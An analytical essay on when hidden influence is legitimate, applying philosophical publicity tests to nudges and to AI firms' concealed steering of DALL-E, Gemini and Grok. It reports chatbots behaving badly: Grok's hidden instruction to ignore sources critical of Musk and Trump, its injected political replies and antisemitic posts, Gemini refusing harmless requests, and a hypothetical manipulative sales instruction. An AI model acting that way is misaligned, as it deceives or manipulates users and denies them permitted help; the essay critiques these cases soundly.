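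Suppose a city plans to inspect the Harbour Café at ten on Tuesday. If it publishes the plan, the owner will scrub the kitchen on Monday night. But the city can publish the rule that inspectors visit every restaurant at least once a year without warning. The rule doesn't help the owner prepare for Tuesday, and it gives him a reason to keep the kitchen clean all year. This case fits Kant's second, positive formula, that maxims which need publicity to succeed agree with both right and politics. He reasoned that a policy that depends on public knowledge has to remove the public's distrust.

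The inspection is an easy case for other reasons too. The secret ends when the inspector arrives. The owner then knows that the city has applied the rule to him, and he can complain if he gets five visits in a year while the café opposite gets none. His only interest in an earlier warning is in hiding dirt, so on Luban's repaired version of Kant's test, the fact that a warning would defeat the inspection does not count against the city.

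It is hard to decide how general the public rule may be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Luban, points out that a maxim is more likely to defeat itself on publication when it is specific than when it is general. Officials could therefore get a dubious secret policy past the test by describing it vaguely enough. The encyclopedia gives the example of courts that aim at social peace but let people think they aim at justice, because people accept rulings that seem just. If the courts published that policy, it might collapse. They could safely publish a more general rule that officials may let people mistake one legitimate goal for another whenever this best serves the real goal. But someone who read and accepted that rule would still not know that it applied to the courts.

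A useful public rule must therefore be specific enough for people to recognise which secrets it covers and object to any it does not. Freedom-of-information law shows that this can work even for an extreme kind of secrecy. An authority sometimes refuses to confirm or deny that a document exists, which US lawyers call a Glomar response, because either answer would reveal what it is trying to protect. According to the encyclopedia, this practice is acceptable as long as the public can discuss the permitted grounds for secrecy and procedural checks are in place. People then know that authorities sometimes give such answers and on what grounds, but not whether the document exists.

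A public rule also gives outsiders something to enforce. Mokrosinska describes how Serbia's intelligence agency refused to give a Belgrade campaign group information that the country's Information Commissioner had ordered it to release. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights found that the agency had violated the group's right to receive information. The group could win without knowing what the files contained because a law governed access and someone other than the agency had applied it. Mokrosinska argues that laws specifying what people may know also define what a state may keep secret. The state therefore sets the limits of its own secrecy, which is a good reason to have someone independent decide whether a particular secret falls within them.

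### Noticing an influence and resisting it

Bovens distinguishes announcing a type of influence from making each instance, or "token", recognisable. The second requirement depends on what a person has to recognise. De Marco and Douglas separate three facts about the cafeteria. The healthy food is at eye level, its position may affect what people choose, and someone put it there for that purpose. Any diner can see where the food is without knowing the other two facts. Bovens requires that a watchful person also be able to identify the intention behind the placement.

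How demanding this test is depends on who counts as watchful. De Marco and Douglas remark that Sunstein could spot the nudge in almost any cafeteria. They doubt that most people could, because many have never heard of such effects and it may be unclear whether anyone arranged the food at all. Nearly every visible nudge passes if the standard is what an expert would notice, but a great many, including harmless ones, fail if it is what an ordinary diner notices.

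Bovens did not define watchfulness, though he suggested that ordinary people could choose to be watchful without training. Viktor Ivanković and Bart Engelen later developed the idea, treating watchfulness as a disposition that enables people to resist or get round nudges. They argue that a society which wants to nudge legitimately should cultivate it. This responds to critics' worry, reported by Schmidt in *The Power to Nudge* (2017), that nudges are hard to place under individual and democratic control because they are less conspicuous than taxes or legal requirements. Citizens who had learned to look for nudges could notice them and complain. Whether a nudge is acceptable might then depend on whether a country's schools teach people about defaults. The weakness of the approach is that it makes the people being nudged partly responsible for guarding against nudges, and a government could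 blame them for not paying attention.

Many writers want people to be able to notice nudges because they assume that nobody can resist an influence without being aware of it. De Marco and Douglas set out the argument in steps before attacking it:

1. A nudge is permissible only if it is easy to resist.
2. It is easy to resist only if the person can easily become aware of it.
3. The person can easily become aware of it only if it is transparent.
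4. Therefore a nudge is permissible only if it is transparent.

De Marco and Douglas reject the claim that easy resistance requires awareness. In their main example, a chief executive wants his workers to buy expensive, unhealthy snacks, so he has the cafeteria put them at eye level and tells none of the office staff. Jacob, an employee who has avoided such food for years, looks for something healthier and takes it. He resists the nudge easily without knowing it exists. Because a critic might reply that Jacob felt no temptation and so had nothing to resist, they add Liliana, who is on a diet and also doesn't know about the plan. The snacks tempt her a little, but she reminds herself why she is dieting and leaves them behind.

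A critic could still insist that resisting a nudge means intending to defy it, which requires awareness. De Marco and Douglas answer that resistibility would then matter much less. Suppose a cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level, and a diner who knows nothing about nudges easily picks the cake she wanted anyway. On the critic's definition, she could not easily have resisted the nudge, but it is hard to believe that this is a strong objection to it. They also point out that disclosure can make resistance harder. If an employer explains that it made a pension scheme the default to increase saving, employees may take this as a recommendation and find it harder to opt out.

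De Marco and Douglas show that resistance doesn't always require awareness, but Jacob and Liliana are favourable examples because both arrived knowing what they wanted. A new colleague with no views on snacks would have no preference to help her resist the placement, and knowing about it might be her only reason to think twice. De Marco and Douglas also leave open whether there are other reasons for transparency, and their example suggests one. Jacob can protect his own lunch without knowing about Giovanni's plan, but he cannot object to it or warn his colleagues. A practice can therefore be easy to resist without being public, so ease of resistance is worth checking separately.

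### Four questions and a ticked box

For practical purposes, the disagreements between these tests come down to four questions:

1. Could the people responsible defend the practice to those it affects, if they knew about it?
2. Have the people responsible stated the policy?
3. Can a person tell when the practice is being applied to her?
4. Does a public rule cover whatever remains secret?

Kant, like Thaler and Sunstein, asks whether a practice could survive being known. Luban's repair helps separate justified objections from attempts at evasion. Hausman and Welch want a statement that the practice is in use, while Bovens wants people to be able to spot each instance of it. Second-order publicity applies to whatever remains secret.

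The answers do not have equal weight. Announcing an indefensible practice doesn't make it defensible, whereas the people responsible can usually write a missing policy statement in an afternoon. It may be acceptable that people can't tell when a practice applies to them if a public rule allows that secrecy, as with unannounced kitchen inspections.

An invented default shows how the answers can differ. A city's online form for parking permits has a pre-ticked box that adds a small gift to a fund for street trees, and anyone can untick it. The city explains on its website that it preselects the gift because more people then give. It does not mention that the form suggests $3, $4 or $5 at random so that the city can find out which amount raises the most money. The table compares this form with three alternatives.

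| Version of the default | Defensible if known? | Policy stated? | Can an applicant tell? | Secrecy under a public rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree fund, amounts vary without notice | Probably | The ticked box, but not the varying amounts | She can see the box, but not that amounts vary | No |
| Tree fund, amounts vary under a published rule about trials | Probably | Yes | She can see the box, but not whether her amount is part of a trial | Yes |
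| Tree fund, fixed amount, explained only in a note beside the box | Probably | No | Yes | Nothing left to cover |
| Mayor's re-election campaign, explained on the website and beside the box | No | Yes | Yes | Nothing left to cover |

The city could defend the tree fund by saying that the gift is small, that unticking the box takes a second and that the trees improve the streets where permit holders park. A critic might reasonably object that the city is taking money from people who don't read forms. To answer that, the city would have to show that few people give by mistake or that it refunds those who do. The same evidence would not justify a pre-ticked box for the mayor's campaign, because a city should not use its permit form to collect money for one candidate, however clearly it labels the box.

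The note beside the box gives each applicant the information she needs when she decides. It is less useful to residents who never apply for a permit, such as a journalist or a voter without a car. They may have views on how the city raises money but no reason to see the form.

The secret trial is the easiest fault to correct. If applicants knew that others were seeing $3, many who saw $5 would change the amount, and the city would learn little about which suggestion works best. The city could instead publish a policy of sometimes varying suggested gifts at random and releasing the amounts and results every January. An applicant who saw $5 still couldn't tell whether her form was part of a trial, but she would know that trials took place. In January she could check whether the city had chosen the amounts at random or had suggested more to people in certain neighbourhoods.

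## Whether a company owes publicity, and whether disclosure is enough

The city with the tree-fund form is a public body, and residents who want to park there need its permit. An AI company doesn't make laws, and nobody has to use its app. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) points out that privately run automated systems now affect people's finances, careers, healthcare and education. That alone doesn't show that a company owes the public an explanation of its conduct.

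### The case for treating companies differently

The simplest argument is that users can leave. A user who dislikes an image app can switch to a rival's, whereas a resident who dislikes the parking form can't get a permit from another city. If enough users switch, the company loses money and has a reason to change. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power* describes a version of this argument in which breaking up the largest platforms would let people "vote with their feet".

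Companies also have editorial freedom. A newspaper editor chooses the front-page story without consulting readers or publishing the discussion behind the choice, and a company that gives its chatbot a house style arguably does something similar. US constitutional law treats governments and companies differently on this point. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, people who said online platforms had censored them during a public health crisis sued government officials for pressing the platforms to do it. According to *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority*, the same constitutional claim would have failed against the platforms.

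Protecting trade secrets is another reason to keep a system prompt private. A prompt may take months of testing, and a rival could copy a published one in minutes. A final reason is that an app that adds a hospital corridor to a picture coerces no one, whereas a state can fine or imprison people who break its rules.

This argument does not permit lying. A butcher does not have to explain to customers how he arranges his window, but he may not call old meat fresh. If the argument succeeds, an AI company has the duties of an honest trader, which already forbid it to present a paid recommendation as the assistant's own judgement, but it has no further duty to defend its choices to the public.

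### Lazar on companies that govern

The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks some companies do have this further duty. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return, and governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. By this definition, a company governs when it decides which requests a chatbot will refuse or which posts millions of people will see. Each decision may matter little to any one person, but the combined effect can be large. A friend who always recommends Tallybook influences a few bakeries, but an assistant that recommends it to a million could put Tallybook's rivals out of business.

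Lazar asks three questions about any power: what it is used for, how it is used, and who has the right to use it. A company that says it has aligned its model with human values has answered only the first. Using power well doesn't establish a right to use it either. In *Lecture I*, Lazar (2024) considers the Oversight Board that Facebook set up to review its decisions about users' posts. He finds the board's rulings often reasonable and its procedures apparently impeccable, but he says it has no authority to govern, because it exists only because Facebook decided it should.

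Lazar derives a publicity requirement from these questions, under which reasonably competent citizens must be able to determine whether those who govern them do so legitimately and have the right to. He imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables in secret and keeps no record of their names. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter that you didn't drop, but he can't prove that he is a constable. Lazar concludes that the town tried and failed to give the constable authority, because authority depends partly on people being able to know about it.

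Lazar thinks companies owe explanations mainly to the political community, not just to the person whose request they steered. They don't have to explain every decision, as long as they could if asked. Where the stakes are low for each person but high in total, he thinks explaining the whole system is more urgent than explaining each decision. So a clear public policy might meet his requirement for the doctor app without a notice on each picture.

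Lazar replies that the argument about coercion wrongly treats coercion as the only way to govern. In *Lecture I* he imagines Pre-Emptopolis, an online city whose designers have made every forbidden action impossible. Nobody can steal there, so nobody needs to obey a law against theft or fear punishment. We would still want to know what gave the designers the right to decide which actions to remove. Lazar adds that traditional law has to be public to work, because people can't follow rules they haven't heard of. But software can enforce rules nobody knows about, as when an app deletes surgeons' names from prompts without telling anyone, so someone has to insist on publicity.

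He replies to the argument about leaving that consent counts only if people have a reasonable alternative, and that giving up digital services altogether is too great a burden to be one. One person also can't consent on behalf of others, and the patients who see the doctor on the clinic's poster never accepted the app's terms. The point about alternatives is weaker for a single image app, since switching to another takes minutes. But a user can't decide to leave over steering she doesn't know about, so anyone who argues that users are free to leave has a reason to favour disclosure.

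In *The Power to Nudge*, Schmidt (2017) doubts that leaving would be enough even then. A company that loses a customer may not learn why, and it may respond with more aggressive marketing. If a nudge increases sales, the company benefits from using it.

Lazar accepts that secrecy is sometimes necessary, for instance to stop businesses from gaming a search engine. In such cases, the explanation can go to the public's representatives instead. He compares this to an army explaining its use of AI to elected representatives in a secure setting without revealing it to the enemy. An AI company could likewise show a system prompt to a regulator or an independent auditor without giving it to competitors.

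Editorial freedom is a good reason to let a company choose the slant of its chatbot's answers, but a much weaker reason to let it conceal that they have one. A newspaper carries its editor's name and shows every reader of an edition the same front page, so critics can see its slant and know whom to blame, whereas a chatbot's answers are private and may differ from user to user. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes private companies' control over speech and access as "power without recognized authorship", and argues that people's acceptance of such power depends on its appearing reasoned, authored and answerable.

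### Replies to Lazar

In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City* (2023), the philosopher Renée Jørgensen agrees that these companies govern, but thinks Lazar exaggerates the contrast with law. Jørgensen points out that law can also work invisibly, by leaving people out. American women could not get credit in their own names until 1974, and they could not disobey that rule by taking out credit anyway. People can also evade software much as they evade censors. Protesters in China held up blank sheets of paper, while their supporters got past online filters by repeatedly posting the words for "good" and "yes".

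Jørgensen would start from the rights of the people governed instead of the authority of those who govern. For an image app, that means asking what users must be able to see, refuse and change. This is easier to answer than who authorised the company, and a product team can act on the answer.

Brinkmann's *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* challenges the idea that ordinary people must be able to tell whether power is legitimate, arguing that they sometimes can't. His example of hidden injustice is a working-class student of colour at a prejudiced college. The tutors treat the student more harshly than the others, he drops out, and everyone, including him, concludes that he lacked talent. Extreme injustice makes power illegitimate, and even extreme injustice can go unnoticed, so power can be illegitimate without ordinary observers being able to know it.

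If Brinkmann is right, a company could publish every instruction in its rewriter without anyone noticing that the pictures demean some group. Publication would not prove that the steering is legitimate. But his argument is no reason to hide what a company could easily reveal, and if wrongs are hard to detect, having more people look for them helps.

Lazar's demand for democratic authorisation is more troubling when applied to AI companies. If elected politicians had to authorise a chatbot's answers about elections, the party in power would gain influence over what voters read about its opponents. Publicity avoids this danger because a company can explain its instructions without getting permission for them. Lazar also says his thesis can be put as a conditional: *if* people use AI systems to govern, they must meet these standards. Adding a corridor to a picture hardly governs anyone, but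 deciding how an assistant with millions of users describes the candidates comes much closer to governing, so the company has a stronger duty to explain itself.

### Reasons that people could accept

Rawls's public reason is one of several views that rely on public justification. In Brinkmann's formulation, an institution's power is legitimate only if it is justifiable to all reasonable people. This means roughly that they could accept it given their actual beliefs, with some allowance for errors. Some theorists require a reason that everyone shares, while others allow people to support the same arrangement for different reasons.

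Whether a user can accept steering toward demographic variety in pictures depends heavily on the reason the company gives. The company behind the doctor app might say that it wants to change people's ideas about who can become a surgeon. A user who thinks companies should keep out of social reform could reasonably reject that reason. The company might instead say that the word "doctor" doesn't specify sex or race, so the app shouldn't show the same sex and race every time. The same user could accept this reason, because she would only have to endorse a sensible way of filling in what the prompt leaves out.

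The more widely acceptable reason also justifies less. It supports varying the people shown when the user hasn't specified them, but not when she has asked for her elderly father or for the staff of a particular hospital in 1910. It also doesn't determine the mix. The app could match the doctors in the user's country, match the world's population or show every group equally often, and reasonable people will disagree about which is best. If the company leaves the model alone, the model will repeat whatever patterns were in its training pictures, so that isn't neutral either. The company can defend one reasonable mix as a default if it says which it chose and lets users override it.

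Political balance raises a similar problem, because people who want it may want different things. Suppose a user asks whether her city should cap rents. An instruction to be balanced could mean giving both sides equal space, giving more weight to the side with better evidence, or reflecting what the public thinks. Each method could favour a different side. Jørgensen discusses Lazar's worry that software designers make so many specific choices that they can't avoid favouring some views of how to live. She replies that letting people post text doesn't mean endorsing everything they post, and that the law takes sides too. Her first point is a better defence of a social network than of a chatbot, because a chatbot writes the answer itself.

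A chatbot company therefore can't credibly claim to take no position, but it can give reasons for its procedure. It might instruct the model to get the facts right, to present each side's case in terms its supporters would recognise, and to say where the evidence is strong. People who disagree about rent caps could accept that procedure, though someone who regards one side's case as propaganda may not. Requiring full public justification for every instruction is probably too demanding. For decisions made in the public's name, Lazar himself suggests that putting the reasons on the public record, so that people can object, probably matters more than having reasons nobody could reasonably reject.

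He also distinguishes justifying a decision, which means showing that it was permissible, from explaining it, which means telling people how and why it came about. If the company varied the doctors to please an advertiser, it could still defend the policy with the sound argument about filling gaps, but the public would not know that an advertiser could change the policy.

### Schmidt on transparency and control

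A company might publish good reasons and still leave users with no say. Schmidt calls it "alien control" when one party has the power to influence another's life and the other does not control that power. He uses an example from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a man who wants to eat less sugar gives his partner the key to the candy cabinet, on condition that he can have it back at 24 hours' notice. The partner restricts what he eats, but on his terms. If she could keep the key for as long as she liked, he would be subject to her will, even if she happened to open the cabinet whenever he asked.

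Control in this sense differs from consent because control has to continue. A user who accepts an assistant's terms in January has consented, but if the company can rewrite the system prompt in March without telling her, she has no control over what the assistant does next.

Schmidt argues that a government can nudge people without subjecting them to alien control if its nudging is transparent and under democratic control. The nudging is transparent enough if it meets Bovens's test of the watchful person, both before and after it takes effect. Democratic control requires elections, courts and regulators, as well as citizens and campaign groups who challenge officials. People don't have to intervene constantly to have control, just as a rider who lets the horse choose the path is still in control if she can pull on the reins. Transparency is necessary for such control but not sufficient, since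 people might know exactly how officials nudge them and still be unable to stop it.

According to Schmidt, company nudges usually fail on both counts. He proposes that democratic governments contain them, which sometimes takes only the threat of regulation. A government can also forbid a harmful default, require a better one or add an influence of its own, such as a traffic-light label on food whose packaging makes it look healthier than it is.

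Democratic control can still leave an individual without a remedy. Suppose a parliament openly debates Bovens's subliminal carrot pictures, approves them by a large majority and publishes the broadcast schedule. Disclosure and the vote give a viewer who opposed the pictures a say in the collective decision, but she can't control their effect on her except by not watching television.

An off switch would solve her problem, but it would protect only the people who find it, and officials wouldn't learn from it that their policy is mistaken. In *Nudge and Democracy*, Farrell (2011) quotes an article he wrote with Cosma Shalizi, which argues that experts who design nudges have no systematic way to discover their own errors because ordinary people can't correct them. A reader replied under the post that voters can punish legislators for a nudge as for any other policy. That is a fair answer for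 a pension law, but nobody can vote out whoever writes a system prompt.

### Whether influence in plain sight can manipulate

Schmidt mostly sets manipulation aside, yet many people's first complaint about hidden steering is that it manipulates them. Whether disclosure removes that complaint depends on what manipulation is. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence that subverts a person's decision-making, typically by exploiting a weakness. Coercion is different because it is open, since someone robbed at knifepoint knows why she is handing over her purse.

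In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), Michael Klenk argues that manipulation need not be hidden. For Klenk, manipulators want a certain result and don't care whether their method shows the other person good reasons for it. A mother who sighs that she'll just spend another Sunday alone may be manipulating her son even though he sees what she is doing, and he may visit anyway.

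Suppose the bakery assistant's system prompt includes the instruction "If the user hesitates over Tallybook, tell her that other bakeries are signing up fast." While this instruction is hidden, it is objectionable on both accounts. If the company publishes the prompt on a help page, the influence is still hidden from an owner who has never opened the page, so on the first account it may still be manipulation. A notice beside the answer, explaining that the company instructs the assistant to push Tallybook and how it does so, would largely meet that objection. On Klenk's account the notice changes little, because the assistant still says whatever sells the product. The company would have to change the instruction, perhaps by telling the assistant to compare prices and features.

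Suppose a hidden instruction tells the assistant to mention each program's worst drawback first, so that owners choose well. This is not manipulation on either account. The instruction is hidden, but it supports the owner's decision instead of subverting it, and the company chose it because it reveals good reasons. The company might still owe the public a statement that it gives such instructions, so showing that a prompt isn't manipulative doesn't settle whether the company should disclose it.

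The hidden-influence account explains why people feel tricked when they discover a secret instruction, but Klenk's account better explains why an instruction can still be objectionable after it is disclosed. A company can use both accounts by checking whether a user could recognise the influence while making up her mind, and whether the company would have written the same instruction if it cared about her having good reasons.

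### What legitimacy needs besides disclosure

Disclosure ends the concealment and gives people the information they need to criticise steering, avoid it or leave, but it doesn't give the company a good reason to steer. The company doesn't have to tell every user every detail. It can keep some details secret, such as the list of names that the doctor app deletes, if it publishes the rule it follows and an independent inspector can check them. But if nobody outside the company can examine the steering, only the company can judge whether its reasons are good.

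Users also need a way to refuse the steering. This might be a setting, or a rule that a specific request overrides the default, so that a user who asks for an elderly male doctor gets one. A disclosed rewriter with no off switch, like the one in DALL-E 3, gives users less control. Some steering can't be optional. If users could switch off the deletion of names, for example, forgers would do so. The company then needs stronger reasons for the steering and a better way for people to object. A surgeon who can't put her own name on a conference poster should be able to ask someone for an exception.

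An objection has to reach someone with the power to change the policy. For the hospital corridor, an ordinary feedback form would be enough. For instructions about how an AI answers political questions, a company should publish its reasons, announce changes and let an independent body examine complaints. If the company appoints that body, as Facebook did, the body may correct many mistakes, but the company still decides how much power the body has.

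## Applying the tests to image prompts and chatbot instructions

OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI have each steered their products in ways users discovered on their own. All three then explained what had happened, so outsiders can apply the four tests to real products: whether the company could defend the steering, whether it had stated the policy, whether a user could tell, and whether a public rule covered the rest.

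### Words OpenAI added to prompts

In July 2022 OpenAI announced a change to its image model, DALL-E 2. When a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without giving a race or gender, the pictures would now better reflect the diversity of the world's population. In the company's own evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI said it applied the technique "at the system level" but did not describe it.

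Users soon worked it out. One of them, Andy Baio, typed the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and got pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Apparently OpenAI's software had added a word to the end of the prompt, and the image model had drawn it on the sign. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) described tests by Richard Zhang that suggested the same thing.

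OpenAI could defend varying the firefighters' race and gender, because the prompt specified neither and the company had announced that aim. But a user could not tell whether OpenAI had changed her prompt, and no public rule limited the words it might add. For the firefighter prompt, the method hardly mattered once the company had announced the result, but people need to know roughly how steering works to recognise its side effects. Someone who asked for a sign had not described a person at all, so the announcement gave her no clue why "black" was written on it.

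OpenAI disclosed far more about the next model. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a technical report on the model's risks, ChatGPT rewrites requests to remove the names of public figures, describe branded objects in generic terms and give people specific attributes. In an early trial, the people in the pictures had been mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to describe people in more varied ways.

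The company also acknowledged that rewriting might change a prompt's meaning, introduce biases of its own or go against what a user wanted. Early versions had added people to scenes that had none. OpenAI published scores showing how closely several set-ups matched the behaviour it wanted. The untuned system scored 60.8 and the one it launched scored 64.0. A second rewriting step would have raised the score to between 75 and 77, but OpenAI left it out after weighing speed, performance and the user's experience.

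Because DALL-E 3 returned its rewritten prompts, outsiders could compare the policy with the practice. Baum and Villasenor (2024) did this in March and April 2024 for *Rendering misrepresentation*. When they asked for "a group of rich people", the rewritten prompt specified "a diverse group", but slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed much diversity. When they asked for "rich people", the rewritten prompt did not mention diversity. They also requested "a successful person" 20 times. None of the rewritten prompts specified ethnicity, gender or age, yet every picture showed someone who appeared to be a young white man.

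That last result shows that the image model must have supplied the person's appearance, because the rewriter had left it open. The pictures alone could not have shown this. The result also shows that OpenAI was not doing what it had led readers to expect, since the system card illustrates the policy with portraits of a single veterinarian.

DALL-E 3 therefore does better than its predecessor on three of the questions. OpenAI had stated the policy, and developers could read what happened to each request. The company also acknowledged that it kept lists of blocked words and explained why, so a public rule covered the secret lists. The first question is harder to answer than it looks, because OpenAI defended the rewriting partly by saying that it made better pictures.

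### What the rewriting cost users

Researchers at the University of Maryland, Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley led an experiment that tested this defence for one kind of task. In *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024), 1,891 participants each wrote prompts to reproduce a target picture as closely as possible. They made at least ten attempts within 25 minutes and could see the target, their earlier prompts and the resulting pictures. Everyone earned $4, and the 20% of participants whose best attempts came closest earned another $8.

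The researchers randomly assigned participants to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with prompts automatically rewritten by GPT-4, a language model. They did not tell participants which version they had or show them the rewritten prompts. They scored the pictures with software that turns each image into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are.

On this measure, people using DALL-E 3 beat people using DALL-E 2 by 0.0164, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. With rewriting, DALL-E 3 users led by only 0.0068, so rewriting removed nearly 58% of the newer model's advantage. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 22% to 94%. A 2025 version of the paper, which analysed 1,893 participants, gives the same estimate with an interval of 40% to 76%.

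A further analysis helps explain the loss. The researchers ran the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 and found that the better model alone accounted for 53% of DALL-E 3's advantage. The other 47% came from people adapting their prompts to it, even though they didn't know which model they had. Their prompts were 24% longer and more descriptive, and DALL-E 3 could make use of the added description.

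Rewriting presumably interfered with this learning. Suppose a participant sees that the boat in her picture is too large and adds the word "small", and GPT-4 then adds a sunset. The next picture reflects both changes, but she knows about only her own. Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed what the participant meant. The gain with rewriting was smaller than the 0.0086 gained by running the old DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3, although that difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

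The comparison may understate the damage, because some participants in the supposedly unaltered group also had their prompts rewritten. The researchers could not turn rewriting off, so they followed OpenAI's documentation and put an instruction not to rewrite ahead of each prompt. This worked much better for them than a similar request had for the developer on OpenAI's forum, but it did not stop every rewrite.

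On the other hand, this rewriter was least suited to tasks like copying a picture. If someone types "a doctor" and hopes for an attractive image, the rewriter can add a corridor and morning light without contradicting the request, but such additions can spoil an attempt to match a target. The experiment does not show that rewriting makes pictures worse in general. It also does not measure the effect of disclosure, because no group saw the rewritten prompts. Participants who saw them might have corrected the errors or just become frustrated.

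The study does show that well-meant rewriting can make users' results worse without their knowing. A participant saw only her own pictures, so she couldn't tell that they would have been closer to the target without GPT-4's help. She would probably have blamed the image model or her own wording. A company that says "We rewrite prompts to improve your pictures" may be right about most users but wrong about her, and it can't always tell from a prompt which kind of user wrote it. If she can read the rewritten prompt, she can judge for herself whether it helps.

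### Google's pictures of people

Google's Gemini app began generating images of people in early February 2024. Within three weeks, users had shown that it was producing images of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", and Google paused the feature on 22 February (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). Google's co-founder Sergey Brin conceded, "we definitely messed up", according to Baum and Villasenor.

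The next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained what had happened in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had "tuned" the feature to avoid known problems with image generators. Because its users live all over the world, someone who asks for football players may want a range of people. But someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that. According to Raghavan, the tuning did not allow for cases that clearly should not show a range, and the model became so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

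The rule Raghavan described, to vary what the prompt leaves open and otherwise follow it, is close to the defensible default for the doctor app, though some critics thought the aim itself was wrong. The images of soldiers broke that rule, so they aren't evidence against it. The aim Google described afterwards may be tidier than the one its staff had worked to, and nobody outside the company could check.

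The execution was clearly at fault by Google's own standard. The mistake is easy to make, because "a German soldier in 1943" doesn't mention race and a crude rule will treat race as unspecified. A better rule has to account for the date and the uniform, which already settle most of the question. Meta made a similar mistake and drew criticism when its image generator produced diverse pictures of the American Founding Fathers.

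If Google had published its rule on launch day, Gemini would still have drawn the soldiers, but people could have reasonably concluded different things from them. Users who knew the rule could have complained that Gemini was breaking it. Without it, they had to guess what Google wanted, and they could plausibly guess that it was determined to put diversity everywhere. Users could also see that Gemini had refused a request but not why, so Raghavan had to deny that Google wanted it to refuse pictures of any particular group.

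The main fault was therefore in the execution. Google's aim was defensible, but secrecy made it harder to defend. The rule passes the first of the four questions, but the product as it ran fails it. Google explained the rule only after the pictures had spread, users could not tell when it was operating, and no public rule covered what remained secret. Even Raghavan's explanation left out the method. "Tuned" could mean rewritten prompts, added instructions or further training, so outsiders still did not know what to inspect to see whether Google had fixed the problem.

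### Three incidents with Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot, which also answers posts on Musk's social network X, had three separate scandals involving its instructions in 2025. Later accounts often confuse them. For example, Neumann and colleagues attribute Grok's racist posts in July to "unauthorized changes", but xAI gave that explanation for the May scandal.

In February, users asked Grok to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. The reasoning it displayed before its answer included an instruction to "ignore all sources" that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that an employee had "pushed the change without asking", that xAI had reversed it and that it was "obviously not in line with our values", as The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reported. Babuschkin also blamed the employee's previous job at OpenAI.

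The instruction worked only partly. While it was active, Grok still called Musk "a notable contender". After xAI withdrew the instruction, Euronews (2025) found that Grok named Musk without hedging. The steering lost its effect because xAI removed the instruction, not because people had learned about it.

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that on 14 May someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the version that replies on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. In the statement, quoted by IT-Online, xAI promised stricter checks, a team to monitor Grok's answers day and night, and publication of its system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site. VentureBeat pointed out that xAI did not give the wording of the change or name the person responsible.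 Grok also questioned the death toll of the Holocaust that month, and The Decoder (2025) noted at the time that xAI had not said whether the same change was to blame.

The July incident is the hardest to interpret because two sets of instructions were active at once. In early July xAI changed the published prompt, instructing Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Fortune (2025) reported that users soon noticed a tilt to the right. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The published line about political incorrectness looked like the obvious cause, and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed it that day.

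A few days later xAI gave a different explanation. It said an update to other code late on 7 July had added outdated instructions to the prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours. xAI tested the instructions and blamed three, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. As a result, Grok responded to hateful threads with more hatred.

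The programmer Simon Willison had read the published prompt on 10 July and guessed that its lines had caused the problem. When xAI published its explanation, he noted that the line about offending people did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. His guess was sensible, but the record he relied on was incomplete. Partial publication can mislead careful readers because they look for the cause in the text they have.

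xAI may have identified the trigger without giving a full explanation. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that a small change to a system prompt doesn't push other companies' models into racism. Experts whom PolitiFact consulted thought that Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably contributed too. If so, even a complete set of prompts would have left out part of the cause.

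The answers to the four questions differ for each set of instructions:

| Instruction | Could xAI defend it? | Had xAI stated it? | Could a user tell? | Did a public rule cover the secrecy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump | No, and xAI disowned it | No | Yes, by reading Grok's reasoning | No |
| May: give a set response on a political topic | No, and xAI disowned it | No | Only that the replies were strange | No |
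| July, published: distrust media opinion, allow "politically incorrect" claims | In part | Yes | Not from an answer | The text was public |
| July, attached by the update: match the post's tone, don't fear offending | Not for a bot that replies to extremists | No | No | No |

The February instruction gets a mixed result because a watchful user could catch it, but xAI could not defend it. xAI deserves some credit for letting users see it. Co-founder Babuschkin wrote, in a post he later deleted but Willison preserved, that xAI did not protect its prompts because users should be able to see them. This openness is probably why the instruction came to light so quickly.

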